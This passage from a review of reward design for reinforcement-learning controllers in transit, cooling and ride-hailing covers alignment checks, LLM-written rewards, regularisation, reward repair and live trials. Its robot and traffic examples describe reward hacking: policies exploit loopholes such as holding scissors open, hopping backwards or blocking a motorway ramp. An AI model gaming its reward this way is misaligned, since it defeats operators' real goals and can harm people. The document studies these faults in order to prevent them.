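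If the designer subtracts 0.1 points for each second of holding, C scores −30. The tie disappears, but C still scores higher than B, so the coefficient rises only to 0.67. With any penalty between 0.2 and 2 points a second, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1, so a perfect coefficient does not show that the reward's weights are right. At 0.3 points, a controller would hold a bus for a minute to remove 19 seconds of headway error, but at 1.9 points it would do so only to remove 115 seconds.

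People can also rank risky behaviours. In Muslimani and colleagues' example, a safe drive earns 10 points, parking earns 0 and a crash earns −50. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4 points per trip, which is more than the parked car earns, but most people would rank the parked car higher.

The comparisons need to cover very different behaviours, or the test may miss faults in parts of the task they leave out. Muslimani and colleagues used partly trained controllers to produce a varied set. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients based on 12 runs were close to those based on 1,200, but a bus network would probably need more than 12. The coefficient also gives every disagreement the same weight, whether a reward reverses the order of two nearly equal evenings or ranks a crash above a safe trip.

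### Two small user studies

In the 2025 study, 11 people with experience of reinforcement learning were shown pairs of rewards for Hungry-Thirsty and had to pick the one that trained better policies. When they saw only the formulas, they were right 65% of the time, and more than half of them did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they had the coefficient, and 95% when they also had a chart of the rankings. However, the "expert" ranking came from the same metric that the researchers used to judge the policies. A real dispatcher's rankings would contain mistakes and might not match any metric.

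Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, set a harder task in which another 11 practitioners chose all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers compared pairs of video clips by eye. All 11 participants saw the total reward for each clip in 15 pairs, and six of them also saw the coefficient, updated after every change to the weights.

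Policies trained on the coefficient group's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of tests, compared with 20% for the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, respectively. The second group's figures would be consistent with one of its five participants writing a reward that always worked and the other four writing rewards that never did. In that case, a second such reward would have nearly halved the gap.

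The coefficient made the work feel easier but not much shorter, averaging 44 changes to the weights instead of 50. The team therefore fitted the weights automatically to 148 of the researcher's comparisons. The resulting policies landed on the pad in 70% of tests, compared with 50% for a standard fitting method, a difference that could be due to chance. Policies trained on the simulator's own reward landed there in every test.

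The choice of fitting method can greatly affect the reward weights. In a racing game, the team used 1,429 comparisons that favoured faster laps to fit a single weight, for progress along the track. Their method set the weight at 7.0, while the standard method set it at 0.5. Laps averaged 271 seconds with the higher weight and 278 seconds with the lower one.

### From stated objectives to weights

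Shi and Knox also use people's preferences to set weights, as the last step of the procedure that begins with a list of stated aims. The middle step uses a causal diagram to shorten the list of measurable outcomes. A designer can leave out an outcome if the reward accounts for all of its direct causes.

For example, passengers' waiting time at a bus stop depends on headways and how many people arrive. Suppose measuring waits directly costs 10 units, tracking headways costs 1 and counting arrivals costs 4. The algorithm would choose headways and arrivals, for a total of 5. It quickly finds the cheapest such set in a large diagram, but someone has to supply the diagram and the costs. The designer must also choose the right form for each term, such as squared headways instead of plain ones.

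In the last step, the designer asks people to choose between hypothetical outcomes. In the bus example, the operator's ranking leaves the holding penalty anywhere between 0.2 and 2 points a second. At the midpoint of 1.1, a 5-minute hold carries the same penalty as 330 seconds of headway error, so the designer can ask which the operator would prefer. If the operator prefers the hold, the penalty should be below 1.1, and otherwise above it. Five questions of this kind narrow the range to less than 0.06 points a second.

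When a reward has several weights, each answer rules out some of the possible combinations of weights. The number of questions needed is roughly proportional to the number of terms, multiplied by a factor that grows slowly with the precision the designer wants.

Shi and Knox consider it an advantage that the answers can never contradict each other, because the procedure never asks a question that earlier answers have settled. But if a tired dispatcher gives one wrong answer, the procedure discards the correct weights, and because later answers can't contradict the wrong one, they will not reveal the mistake. Repeating a few questions would be a sensible safeguard.

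Shi and Knox prove that their selection algorithm finds the cheapest set, and they take the limit on the number of questions from earlier mathematical work. They have not tested the procedure with people or trained a controller on a reward it produced. It is unknown whether dispatchers could draw the causal diagram or answer the questions reliably.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in reward design. In a typical system, a model reads a description of the task and writes several rewards as computer code. The system trains a policy on each reward, keeps the best reward and prompts the model to improve it. In one round of a task in which a robot presses a button, the policies trained on eight such rewards had success rates from 0% to 89%.

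*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six of these methods on simulated robots and tests 30 design choices separately. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training when its own reward was highest
- summarising the feedback given to the model
- ranking rewards by task success
- giving the model a history of four turns

Further rounds brought smaller and smaller gains, probably because the model mostly adjusted weights instead of changing the structure of the reward.

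High scores did not guarantee good behaviour. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the policies. On tasks with a humanoid robot, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple programs that scored about as well on the walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place. In another task, a robot that scored well for scratching a patient's arm at one point pressed with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. The benchmark's reward, which served as the evaluation metric, was at fault in these cases, so a better search for rewards would not have solved the problem.

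*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often rewards written by a language model failed. It examined two existing methods, Eureka and URDP, on 20 tasks for simulated robot hands.

| Outcome | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| High reward, but the task failed | 10.4% | 4.7% |
| No useful learning signal | 21.2% | 12.6% |

In one failure, the reward included a term for how far a pair of scissors was open, so the robot held them slightly open and collected points without finishing the job. The percentages cover all the rewards the language models wrote, including ones the methods would later discard. They therefore overstate the risk from the final choice, as long as the method can measure success correctly. A different language model might produce different rates.

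Yang and colleagues also tested rewards without training anything. They recorded people steering a real robot through three tasks, with 25 successes and 25 failures for each, and compared every success with every failure. Rewards that the language model wrote in one attempt gave the success a higher average score in 54% of pairs, little better than guessing. Rewards written using the team's causal diagram, which was built from earlier training runs, scored the success higher in 96.5% of pairs.

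### How much applies to dispatch, transit and energy

Several faults from the driving audit also appear in operational rewards. The one-car elevator problem leaves out passengers who take the stairs, the Amsterdam elevator reward penalises the wait behind a full car twice, and one of the cooling studies omits the constants needed to interpret its weights. These examples are not a systematic sample, so they do not show how common the faults are in operations. The audit's failure rates apply to driving research up to about 2020 and should not serve as estimates for buses or power grids.

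The arithmetic behind the checks does transfer, but with a different baseline. Parking is a safe alternative for a car but strands a bus's passengers, so a transit operator should compare the new behaviour with the existing timetable. An energy operator can use the same arithmetic to check how much risk the reward allows. In the data-centre reward with New York weather, one degree above the limit counts as much as 20 kilowatts of power. Suppose less cooling would save 10 kilowatts for an hour but might leave a room five degrees too hot. Cooling less then scores better if the chance of overheating is below one in ten. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the operator would be accepting up to a one-in-ten chance of overheating to save a dollar.

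The results on language models are harder to apply to operational control. The robot tasks have a clear test of success, such as whether the robot pressed a button, which the system can use to choose among rewards. A dispatch centre has no single test of success, so a language model would tune its rewards to whatever metric the company supplied. However, waiting times and voltages are logged as numbers, so a judge would not have to estimate them from video, as happens in some of the robot systems.

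Operations also involve more people with conflicting interests than the user studies, which each had one source of preferences. Muslimani and colleagues leave the case of several experts to future work. In the bus example, passengers at the stops might consider evenings A and C equally good, because they don't notice the hold. Their coefficient for the headway reward would then be 1, compared with the operator's 0.55. Calculating the coefficient separately for each group would show which groups the reward suits, but the operator would still have to decide whose ranking to follow.

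Comparing successes with failures may be the easiest of these tests for an operator to adopt. A bus company could ask its staff to pick good and bad days from its records and check that the proposed reward scores the good days higher. The test would cover only the kinds of failure in the records, and a learned controller may fail in new ways.

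## Which training methods limit the harm from a wrong reward?

Checks before training can miss faults that appear only when a controller starts to exploit them, so it also matters how much harm a wrong reward does during training. An adaptive multiplier can find the right penalty weight for a known limit, and early stopping can end training before the true reward is likely to fall. Other methods add information that the written reward lacks, such as how the system runs now, which of two results people prefer, or what an experienced operator would have done.

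### Staying close to the existing policy

Pan and colleagues used the distance from a trusted policy to look for bad controllers after training. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar distance during training, in a technique called regularisation. Their controller maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for behaving differently from a trusted base policy. The reasoning is that a proxy is most trustworthy in situations the base policy often visits.

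They prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves:

true gain/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Each gain is the new policy's average reward minus the base policy's. The two σs are the standard deviations of the rewards under the base policy, and dividing by them puts both gains on the same scale. The correlation between the two rewards under the base policy is r. The last quantity, χ² (chi-squared), measures how differently the two policies divide their time among the combinations of state and action:

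χ² = Σ (new share − base share)²/base share

Dividing by the base share gives heavy weight to time spent in rarely visited situations. If the proxy gain is larger than the square-root term, the true reward must have risen. That term shrinks as r approaches 1, so a better proxy needs a smaller penalty.

The earlier loophole example, where r was 0.43, shows how the bound works. The base policy split its time almost evenly between poor and good service and spent 1% of it in a loophole that scored 2 on the proxy and −5 on the true reward. Suppose a controller can divide its time among these three conditions in any proportion.

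| New policy | χ² | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the loophole | 99 | −10.5 | −5.4 |
| Always good service | 1.02 | +0.04 | +0.56 |
| 96% good service, 4% loophole | 1.03 | +0.17 | +0.31 |

The last policy has the highest guarantee, so a controller maximising the bound would choose it. It raises the true reward but uses the loophole four times as often as the base policy. Regularisation limits the use of a loophole without removing the incentive to use it.

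To apply the formula, an operator needs to know r, which depends on the true reward. The operator could estimate r by having staff rate a sample of moments from the operating records. In the example, a random sample of 100 moments has a 37% chance of containing none from the loophole, in which case the formula would give a penalty of zero.

The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches and actions it sometimes takes there, which excludes new kinds of behaviour, however good. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments a policy could improve both rewards without the guarantee ever rising above zero.

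### Why penalising different actions is not enough

Developers of language models usually penalise differences between the two policies' action probabilities, which are easier to calculate than differences in how often each combination of state and action occurs. The two penalties are equivalent for a model that gives one answer to one prompt, but they can be very different for a controller that makes a long series of decisions.

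A controller with a 1% chance each minute of taking an action that leads to a state it can't leave has a 45% chance of being in that state after an hour. If training raises the chance per minute to 2%, the action probabilities hardly change, but the chance after an hour rises to 70%. Laidlaw and colleagues use a case of this kind to prove that almost no penalty on changes in action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two insulin policies with similar doses and very different glucose levels are a medical example.

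They also prefer χ² to the more common Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio between the shares. If a controller spends all its time in a condition that the base policy enters 1% of the time, the KL divergence is 4.6 and the square root of χ² is about 10. If the base policy's share falls to 0.01%, the KL divergence doubles to 9.2, while the square root of χ² rises to 100. In a situation that existing practice almost never reaches, the proxy reward must therefore be much higher to outweigh a χ² penalty than a KL penalty.

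A large system has too many combinations of state and action to list the share of time a policy spends on each. Laidlaw and colleagues instead train a second neural network to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's. They use its output to estimate the ratio between the two policies' shares, and calculate the penalty from that ratio. They alternate between training this network and training the controller.

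### Results in traffic, epidemics and insulin

The table adds the two penalties, both using χ², to the earlier results for these tasks. The figures are median true rewards, and closer to zero is better. The last column shows how much of the gap the occupancy penalty closed between the base policy and a controller trained on the true reward.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Gap closed |
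|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic merge (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | 84% |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | 11% |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.5 | 86% |

Both penalties prevented the disasters. The penalty on actions improved on the base policy only in traffic, while the occupancy penalty did so in all three tasks. The gain in the epidemic task was small, and even the best variant, which applied KL divergence to the shares of time in each state, closed only 21% of the gap.

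These figures are for the best penalty weight of those tested, which Laidlaw and colleagues identified using the true reward. An operator would have to choose the weight without knowing the true reward. The next table shows how much worse the results with the occupancy penalty would have been if the wrong weight had been chosen.

| Penalty weight, relative to the best | Traffic merge (thousands) | Insulin (thousands) |
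|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −54.35 | −93.3 |
| One half | −1.35 | −55.2 |
| Best | −1.15 | −47.5 |
| 2.5 times | −1.38 | −50.9 |
| 5 times | −1.85 | −113.3 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |

In traffic, setting the penalty to five times the best weight lost more than half of the possible improvement, but at a quarter of the best weight, the controller blocked the ramp again. At half the best weight, the median result looks safe, but results varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 30,000) that at least one run must have gone badly wrong. A heavy penalty therefore seems the safer choice in traffic, but in the insulin task, the heaviest penalty produced a policy worse than the base policy. In theory, a very heavy penalty should reproduce the base policy, so the training itself probably failed.

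The quality of the base policy also limits the gain. If the existing timetable is poor, a heavy penalty keeps the controller close to poor service, and a light one lets it exploit the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* argues that no choice of penalty is likely to produce near-optimal results in this case, and that the operator has to change the reward.

### Repairing a reward with comparisons

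The method in *Repairing Reward Functions* keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction to it:

repaired reward = written reward + g

The function g is a neural network that takes the current state, the action and the next state as inputs, and its output starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a controller on the current reward, then records runs of this controller and of a reference policy, such as the existing way of operating. People say which run they prefer in each pair, and the program fits g to all the answers so far. Training then starts again with the repaired reward.

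The answers alone don't determine g. In the motorway merge, blocking the ramp gave an average speed of 28.6 metres per second and merging gave 27. If people prefer the merge, the program could add 2 to the merging run's score or subtract 2 from the blocking run's score. Either change would put the runs in the right order. The method favours the subtraction, because raising the score of the reference policy's run would reward the controller for copying a policy that may be mediocre.

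It does this with two extra terms in the loss function used to fit g. The first keeps the correction small on both runs in a pair when the written reward already ranked them correctly. The second keeps the correction small on the run that people preferred when the written reward ranked the pair wrongly. The weight on both terms falls as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so they can't permanently prevent a correction that people's answers support.

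This design suits rewards that overrate bad behaviour, but the method also worked on rewards that underrated good behaviour. For example, it repaired an epidemic reward in which the penalty for critical illness was 20 times too small, and a traffic reward with no term for speed.

### How many comparisons does a repair need?

Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the epidemic. At one minute per comparison, a person would need about 6, 25 and 104 hours to complete a round. After two rounds, the repaired reward produced substantially better insulin and epidemic policies than any alternative. In traffic, it did about as well as learning a reward from scratch.

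An operator might not have to make all 6,241 epidemic comparisons. They pair each of 79 runs of one policy with each of 79 runs of the other, so they involve only 158 different runs. If the operator's judgements were consistent, about 1,000 well-chosen comparisons would be enough to rank all 158, and the program could infer the rest from that ranking. Comparing runs would still be demanding, since each epidemic run covers 192 days.

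In the experiments, a program rather than people generated the answers from the true reward, with occasional random errors that were more likely when two runs were nearly equal. In a small test world where a robot waters tomatoes, slightly noisier answers did no harm. Results got worse when the noise doubled, which would reduce the accuracy on a pair from 90% to 75%. Real dispatchers may also share a bias, such as a preference for familiar routines, and more comparisons would not average it out.

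Learning a reward from scratch was less stable. More comparisons sometimes made the resulting policies worse before they improved again. In the tomato world, a reward learned from 1,800 comparisons gave points for being at a tomato plant, because people had preferred runs that visited more plants. The robot then stayed at one plant. The written reward already contained some information about the task that otherwise had to be learned from the comparisons.

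Repair failed to reach near-optimal results in the tomato world when the starting reward was a random neural network, and *Repairing Reward Functions* recommends learning from scratch in that case. Repair therefore needs a written reward that is at least partly right, but it doesn't need a good reference policy. Results were largely unchanged with a random reference policy, because its runs only had to provide a useful contrast. This gives repair a clear advantage over regularisation for an operator whose existing service is poor.

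The choice of runs to compare also matters. An earlier repair method mostly compared runs of its current policy. In all of these runs in the tomato world, the policy headed for a sprinkler that made the plants look watered, so the comparisons gave no information about the plants elsewhere.

Comparing policies only with the reference policy can also stop the correction of the reward too soon. Suppose a bus company's reward ranks three holding strategies A, B and C in that order, but C serves passengers best. The reference strategy is better than A but worse than B. In the first round, people prefer the reference to A, and the correction lowers A's score. The controller switches to B, which people prefer to the reference. The corrected reward also scores B above the reference, so the program makes no further correction, and nobody compares B with C.

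### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an older method for inferring what the designer meant, which requires no comparisons. It is based on the observation that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind, so the formula is good evidence about what they want in those situations and weak evidence about anything else.

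The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × average true reward of the resulting behaviour)

The constant β describes how skilled the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the reward that the designer wrote.

Suppose an engineer writes a traffic signal reward using a simulated junction that has no pedestrians, and so gives pedestrian waiting a weight of 0. A weight of 1 or 5 would have produced the same behaviour in that simulation, so if the three weights were equally likely before the engineer chose 0, they remain equally likely afterwards. At a real junction, plan A saves drivers 100 minutes and adds 40 minutes of pedestrian waiting, while plan B saves drivers 60 minutes and adds 5 minutes of pedestrian waiting.

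| Possible weight on pedestrians | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 55 |
| 5 | −100 | 35 |

A controller that maximizes the formula as written chooses plan A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the controller choose the plan with the best result under the worst plausible reward, which here is plan B. If the simulation had included pedestrians and the engineer had still written 0, the 0 would have been evidence that the engineer meant it.

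Experiments with the method used a simulated robot crossing a grid. The designer's map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5% of the test map was lava, which the reward didn't cover. The robot entered the lava less often when it treated the reward as evidence of the designer's goal than when it took the reward literally. Treating the reward as evidence also helped in a test where two sensors gave matching readings on the training map but conflicting readings on lava. The benefit was smaller when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier often mistook lava for something familiar.

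The method has not become a practical tool for large systems. The experiments used rewards that were weighted sums of known features, and the calculation required solving a planning problem for many candidate rewards. Caution also makes a robot miss opportunities, because one that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. A signal controller with the same caution might not use a newly opened bus lane.

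Later work has tried other ways to recover the designer's aim. *Repairing Reward Functions* describes methods that use the designer's beliefs about how the environment works, people's explanations of which features matter, or corrections to individual actions. Other researchers learn a range of plausible rewards from human data, so that a controller can allow for errors in any one of them. None of these approaches requires people to write a perfect reward formula, but each requires something else from them.

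### Learning from an operator's corrections

Dispatchers and signal engineers often override automatic decisions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) developed a method that learns from both such corrections and a proxy reward. They assumed that both contain mistakes, but usually in different situations.

A person reviews a short stretch of the controller's behaviour and may replace one action with a better one. The program then adjusts the controller's value estimates until the corrected action has the highest value by a set margin. Suppose a signal controller assigns a value of 12 to keeping the current phase and 10 to changing it, and an engineer says it should have changed. With a margin of 1, the error is 12 + 1 − 10 = 3, and training reduces it to zero by raising the value of changing, lowering the value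 of keeping, or both.

The program then trains on the proxy reward as usual, which spreads the effect of the correction to the situations that lead up to the corrected one. To prevent the proxy from undoing the correction, the program keeps training on the corrections at the same time. In situations that nobody has corrected, it also discourages sudden departures from the actions that a recent copy of the controller prefers.

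Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Atari games and on a simulated motorway, with corrections for at most 1% of the controller's steps. An imperfect, previously trained controller made the corrections in place of a person. The table gives average scores for four of the games when the larger number of corrections was allowed.

| Game | Simulated person | Proxy only | Corrections only | Both |
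|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Ms Pacman | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 23,344 |

The combination did better than either source alone in all four games, and in Seaquest it also beat the simulated person. But these results are weak evidence that the method limits the harm from a wrong reward. The simulated person had learned from the same reward that served as the proxy, so its corrections mainly passed on the skill of a better-trained controller.

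The motorway test is more relevant. Its simulated person had learned from a reward for speed, lane changes and avoiding crashes, and some of the proxies left out one or more of these. With 1,500 corrections, the controller quickly matched the simulated person's performance with every proxy. Training on the proxies alone gave unstable and often worse results. The method also tolerated some mistakes, and performance fell little when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

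In a small study with human participants, a controller trained on 500 corrections and a proxy reward that only penalised crashes drove fast on a motorway but crashed in 22% of its runs. A controller that only copied the corrections drove slightly slower and crashed in 41%. Combining the corrections with the proxy was clearly better, but both crash rates are too high for public roads.

Corrections work best when a person can recognise a better action at the time. A dispatcher can see that a full bus should leave now, but would find it much harder to say which of yesterday's hundred holds caused a shortage of buses in the evening. Comparing whole days would suit that problem better. Jiang and colleagues' method also requires a fixed list of actions, which a signal controller has but a generator with continuously adjustable output does not.

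### Policies with an adjustable weight

Sometimes the operator knows the aims and can measure them, but the right balance between them changes. The owner of the Amsterdam building would have had to retrain the elevator controller to put more weight on energy. A weight-conditioned policy avoids the retraining by taking the weight as an input, alongside the state of the system. During training, the program draws a new weight for each run, passes it to the controller and uses it to calculate the reward, so a single neural network learns to act under a range of weights.

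Priority for buses at traffic signals is a natural use. Suppose the reward is

r = −(seconds of car delay) − w × (seconds of bus delay)

A bus is approaching on a side road. An early green would save it 20 seconds but delay 12 cars by 15 seconds each, or 180 car-seconds. If a second of bus delay counts w times as much as a second of car delay, the controller should give the early green when 20w is more than 180, which means when w is more than 9. The city could set w to 15 in the rush hour and 5 at night, or raise it on a day when buses are running late, without retraining the controller.

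The operator still has to measure what each setting does, for instance by running the policy in a simulator at ten weights and recording both delays. A higher weight on a group doesn't always help it. When Cabrejas Egea and Connaughton trained separate controllers with a throughput reward, more weight on pedestrians made pedestrians wait longer. Learning every weight at once is harder for a network, and it may do badly near the ends of its range. The trade-off can also jump, as in the ride-hailing example where no fixed penalty gave exactly 5% late responses.

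Adjusting the weight w helps only when the reward measures the right things but weights them wrongly. In the example, if each car carries one person, the early green saves passengers time overall only when the bus has more than nine people aboard. A controller that counts vehicles gives a bus with 40 passengers the same priority as one with three, and no value of w can be right for both. The formula also omits pedestrians, so changing w can't make the controller account for their waiting. Fixing either fault requires changing the reward formula itself, and usually the sensors too.

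### What each method needs and what it can fix

The methods make different demands, so an operator's choice depends partly on what is already available.

| Method | What the operator must supply | What it can address | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularisation | An acceptable base policy and a penalty weight | Any fault that leads to behaviour rare under the base policy | Faults in existing practice, and some use of the loophole |
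| Reward repair | A partly correct reward, contrasting runs and hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Wrong weights, wrong quantities and missing aims, if people can see the harm in a run | Errors that people share, and better policies that nobody compares |
| Inverse reward design | The situations the designer had in mind and a set of possible rewards | Aims left out because they did not arise in those situations | Mistakes about the situations the designer did consider |
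| Corrections | People who can recognise a better action at the time | Wrong weights or quantities that lead to visibly bad actions | Harm that builds up slowly |
| Adjustable weight | A complete list of measurable aims | Wrong weights | Wrong quantities and missing aims |

A bus company with a sound timetable and experienced dispatchers could combine several of these methods. It might penalise the controller for departing from the timetable, have dispatchers compare the resulting days of service with ordinary ones, and correct the reward where the dispatchers disagree with it. *Repairing Reward Functions* tested a similar combination, using a penalty for departing from a reference policy and a learned correction to the reward. The combination did no better than the correction alone in any of the tasks, probably because the penalty kept the controller close to a weak reference policy. The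 result might be different with a stronger one.

Scope misspecification is the hardest fault for all five methods. If a city records traffic only on its main roads, the penalty for leaving the base policy can't directly reflect queues that a new signal policy moves onto side streets. People comparing two runs on a control-room screen would see faster traffic on the main roads and prefer the harmful policy. The city would first have to collect data from the side streets or listen to the people who live there.

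## What has live operation shown?

In live trials, learned controllers have mostly improved the metrics operators chose, and no harm from a mismatched reward was reported in the trials described here. This is weaker evidence that the rewards matched operators' objectives than it seems, because people or fixed rules usually controlled much of what could have gone wrong.

### Two bus routes in Chicago

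*Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and Zhao, 2025) describes pilots on two busy Chicago routes. To the researchers' knowledge, these were the first live use of reinforcement learning to control buses. The controller recommended how long to hold a bus, in steps of 30 seconds. Its reward combined the waiting and riding times of all passengers affected by a hold before the next holding point. The team trained it in a simulator based on real operating data, where drivers carried out between 50% and 100% of each hold.

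The controller relied on supervisors to hold buses. A web app showed them each approaching bus, how late it was and the recommended hold. The supervisor gave the driver the instruction in person and then confirmed it in the app. The system also calculated the hold that would even out the headways, as an alternative when the learned advice looked wrong.

The Route 81 pilot ran for five weekdays in October 2022, when a driver shortage was forcing the agency to cancel 15% to 25% of the route's trips. Supervisors adjusted departures from one terminal during the morning and afternoon peaks. In the Route 66 pilot, they held buses at three stops along the route on weekday afternoons for two weeks in November 2023. The table compares each pilot with the two weeks before it. The 90th percentile is the level that one trip in ten exceeded.

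| | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 20.7 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 22.2 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
| Average wait (min) | 7.25 → 6.62 | 8.28 → 6.63 | 5.13 → 4.83 |
| Run time, 90th percentile (min) | 59.9 → 57.1 | 61.8 → 60.7 | 71.9 → 71.2 |
| Passengers aboard, 90th percentile | 56.0 → 54.0 | 65.0 → 54.9 | 60.0 → 56.7 |

More buses ran on Route 81 during the afternoon pilot, which explains part of the 20% fall in waiting. If the spacing between buses had stayed as uneven as before, the extra trips would have cut the average wait by about 6%. The remaining improvement is about 15%. On Route 66, fewer buses ran than before, so the 6% fall in waiting corresponds to a fall of about 9% with the same number of buses.

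This kind of comparison cannot isolate the effect of the learned advice, because the agency also assigned extra supervisors to the routes and gave them better information. Rodriguez and colleagues also noticed that the usual afternoon supervisor on Route 81 had been less effective than the morning one. The pattern along Route 66 is better evidence that holding worked, because waits got shorter after the stops used for holding but stayed the same or got longer before them. Even so, the simpler rule for evening out headways might have done just as well.

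Drivers often ignored the advice. On Route 81, supervisors gave instructions for 80 of the 158 trips, and drivers left within 45 seconds of the instructed time on 28 of those 80, or 18% of all trips. On Route 66, where a supervisor stood at the stop, drivers followed 57% of the 174 instructions. When drivers on Route 81 disobeyed, they tended to leave closer to the timetable than the supervisor had asked. Some worried that leaving late would shorten their break at the other end of the route.

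### What the bus reward left out

The reward had no terms for punctuality, drivers' breaks, crowding or connections with other routes. Fixed limits protected punctuality and drivers' breaks instead. The system never recommended holding a bus that would already leave more than five minutes late. At the terminal, it also ruled out departures more than four minutes early and guaranteed a minimum break. Without such limits, the controller might have earned more reward by further delaying a bus that was already late.

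Crowding and connections had no such protection, but both improved. Regular spacing between buses spreads passengers more evenly and spares people who change buses from the longest gaps. At stops beyond the first holding stop on Route 66, the 75th-percentile transfer time was shorter than before the pilot.

Rodriguez and colleagues evaluated only part of what the controller had learned to improve. They report waiting times but not riding times, so the results do not show how much time passengers lost on held buses. They also calculated waiting times from headways instead of observing passengers, which leaves out the extra wait of anyone who could not board a full bus.

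Supervisors sometimes acted on aims of their own. Eight times on Route 66, they turned a badly delayed bus around before the end of its route so that its next trip could start on time. The few passengers aboard had to get off and wait for the following bus. The controller could not take this action and had no reward for using it well.

### Cooling two buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier trial by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls. The two sites were a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings for the chiller plant, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps running.

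The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use. Comfort and safe operation of the equipment were treated as constraints, with 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on sensor readings. At each step, the program discarded actions that broke a limit or that it predicted would lead to a sensor reading outside its limits. It then usually chose the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a margin for uncertainty. This design avoided the arbitrary weighting of energy against comfort found in many simulation studies. Luo and colleagues say they had found it very hard to get specific penalty values from the people involved.

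The learned controller and Trane's existing rules ran on alternate days for about three months at each site. The team excluded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often as the existing rules did. Engineers had tuned Trane's rules before the trial, which made them a demanding comparison.

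Writing the limits was difficult too. The building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in mathematical form. Sometimes their limits conflicted and left no permitted action, and control returned to the existing rule-based controller. Other limits kept the learned controller from taking efficient actions that the existing controller took regularly. Some were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team and Trane had to work through these cases and relax the limits.

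Operators can notice when limits are too strict, because the controller stops or visibly misses savings. A missing limit would be harder to notice, because energy use would fall and no alarm would sound.

A faulty sensor can have the same effect as a missing limit. In one case, the supply water had to read 45°F or lower on a main sensor, but the chillers' own sensors read 2°F higher. The learned controller set the chillers to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as a useful correction, which is right if the chillers' sensors were wrong. But if the main sensor was reading too low, the water was at 47°F and the controller was saving energy by breaking the limit.

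The reward may also have been too narrow, because it covered only the chiller plant. Warmer water can make fans elsewhere in a building work harder. A whole-building meter would show whether higher energy use outside the plant had offset some of the saving.

### Cooling research since 2022

Few later studies have tested reinforcement learning on real equipment. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still relies on the 2022 trials as evidence for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling. Rawat does not count Google's data centres, having found no public first-hand source confirming that a learned controller of this kind runs them. However, Luo and colleagues describe their algorithm as similar to the one used in those data centres.

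*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) reviewed 28 studies of data-centre control, not all of which used reinforcement learning. Eighteen tested their methods only in simulation, and five reached physical equipment or a working facility. None of the studies accounted for water use, although Ullah and colleagues classified them from their abstracts and may have missed some details. The omission matters because cooling towers evaporate water, and a controller rewarded only for saving electricity is not trained to save it, even where water is scarce.

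### Ride-hailing

Ride-hailing companies have published some of the largest live tests. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, describe a system at DiDi that learns how much a driver can expect to earn from each location. Every two seconds, a conventional program matches drivers with requests, scoring each possible match partly on these estimates. The reward is the fare, smoothed to remove short-lived price changes. DiDi monitors drivers' total income and the shares of requests that drivers accept and that end in a completed trip.

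In a two-week test in five cities, DiDi switched between the learned system and its usual method every three hours. The table shows the change in each measure.

| City | Driver income | Completed requests | Accepted requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| II | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
| IV | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |
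| Weighted average | +1.34% | +0.42% | +0.30% |

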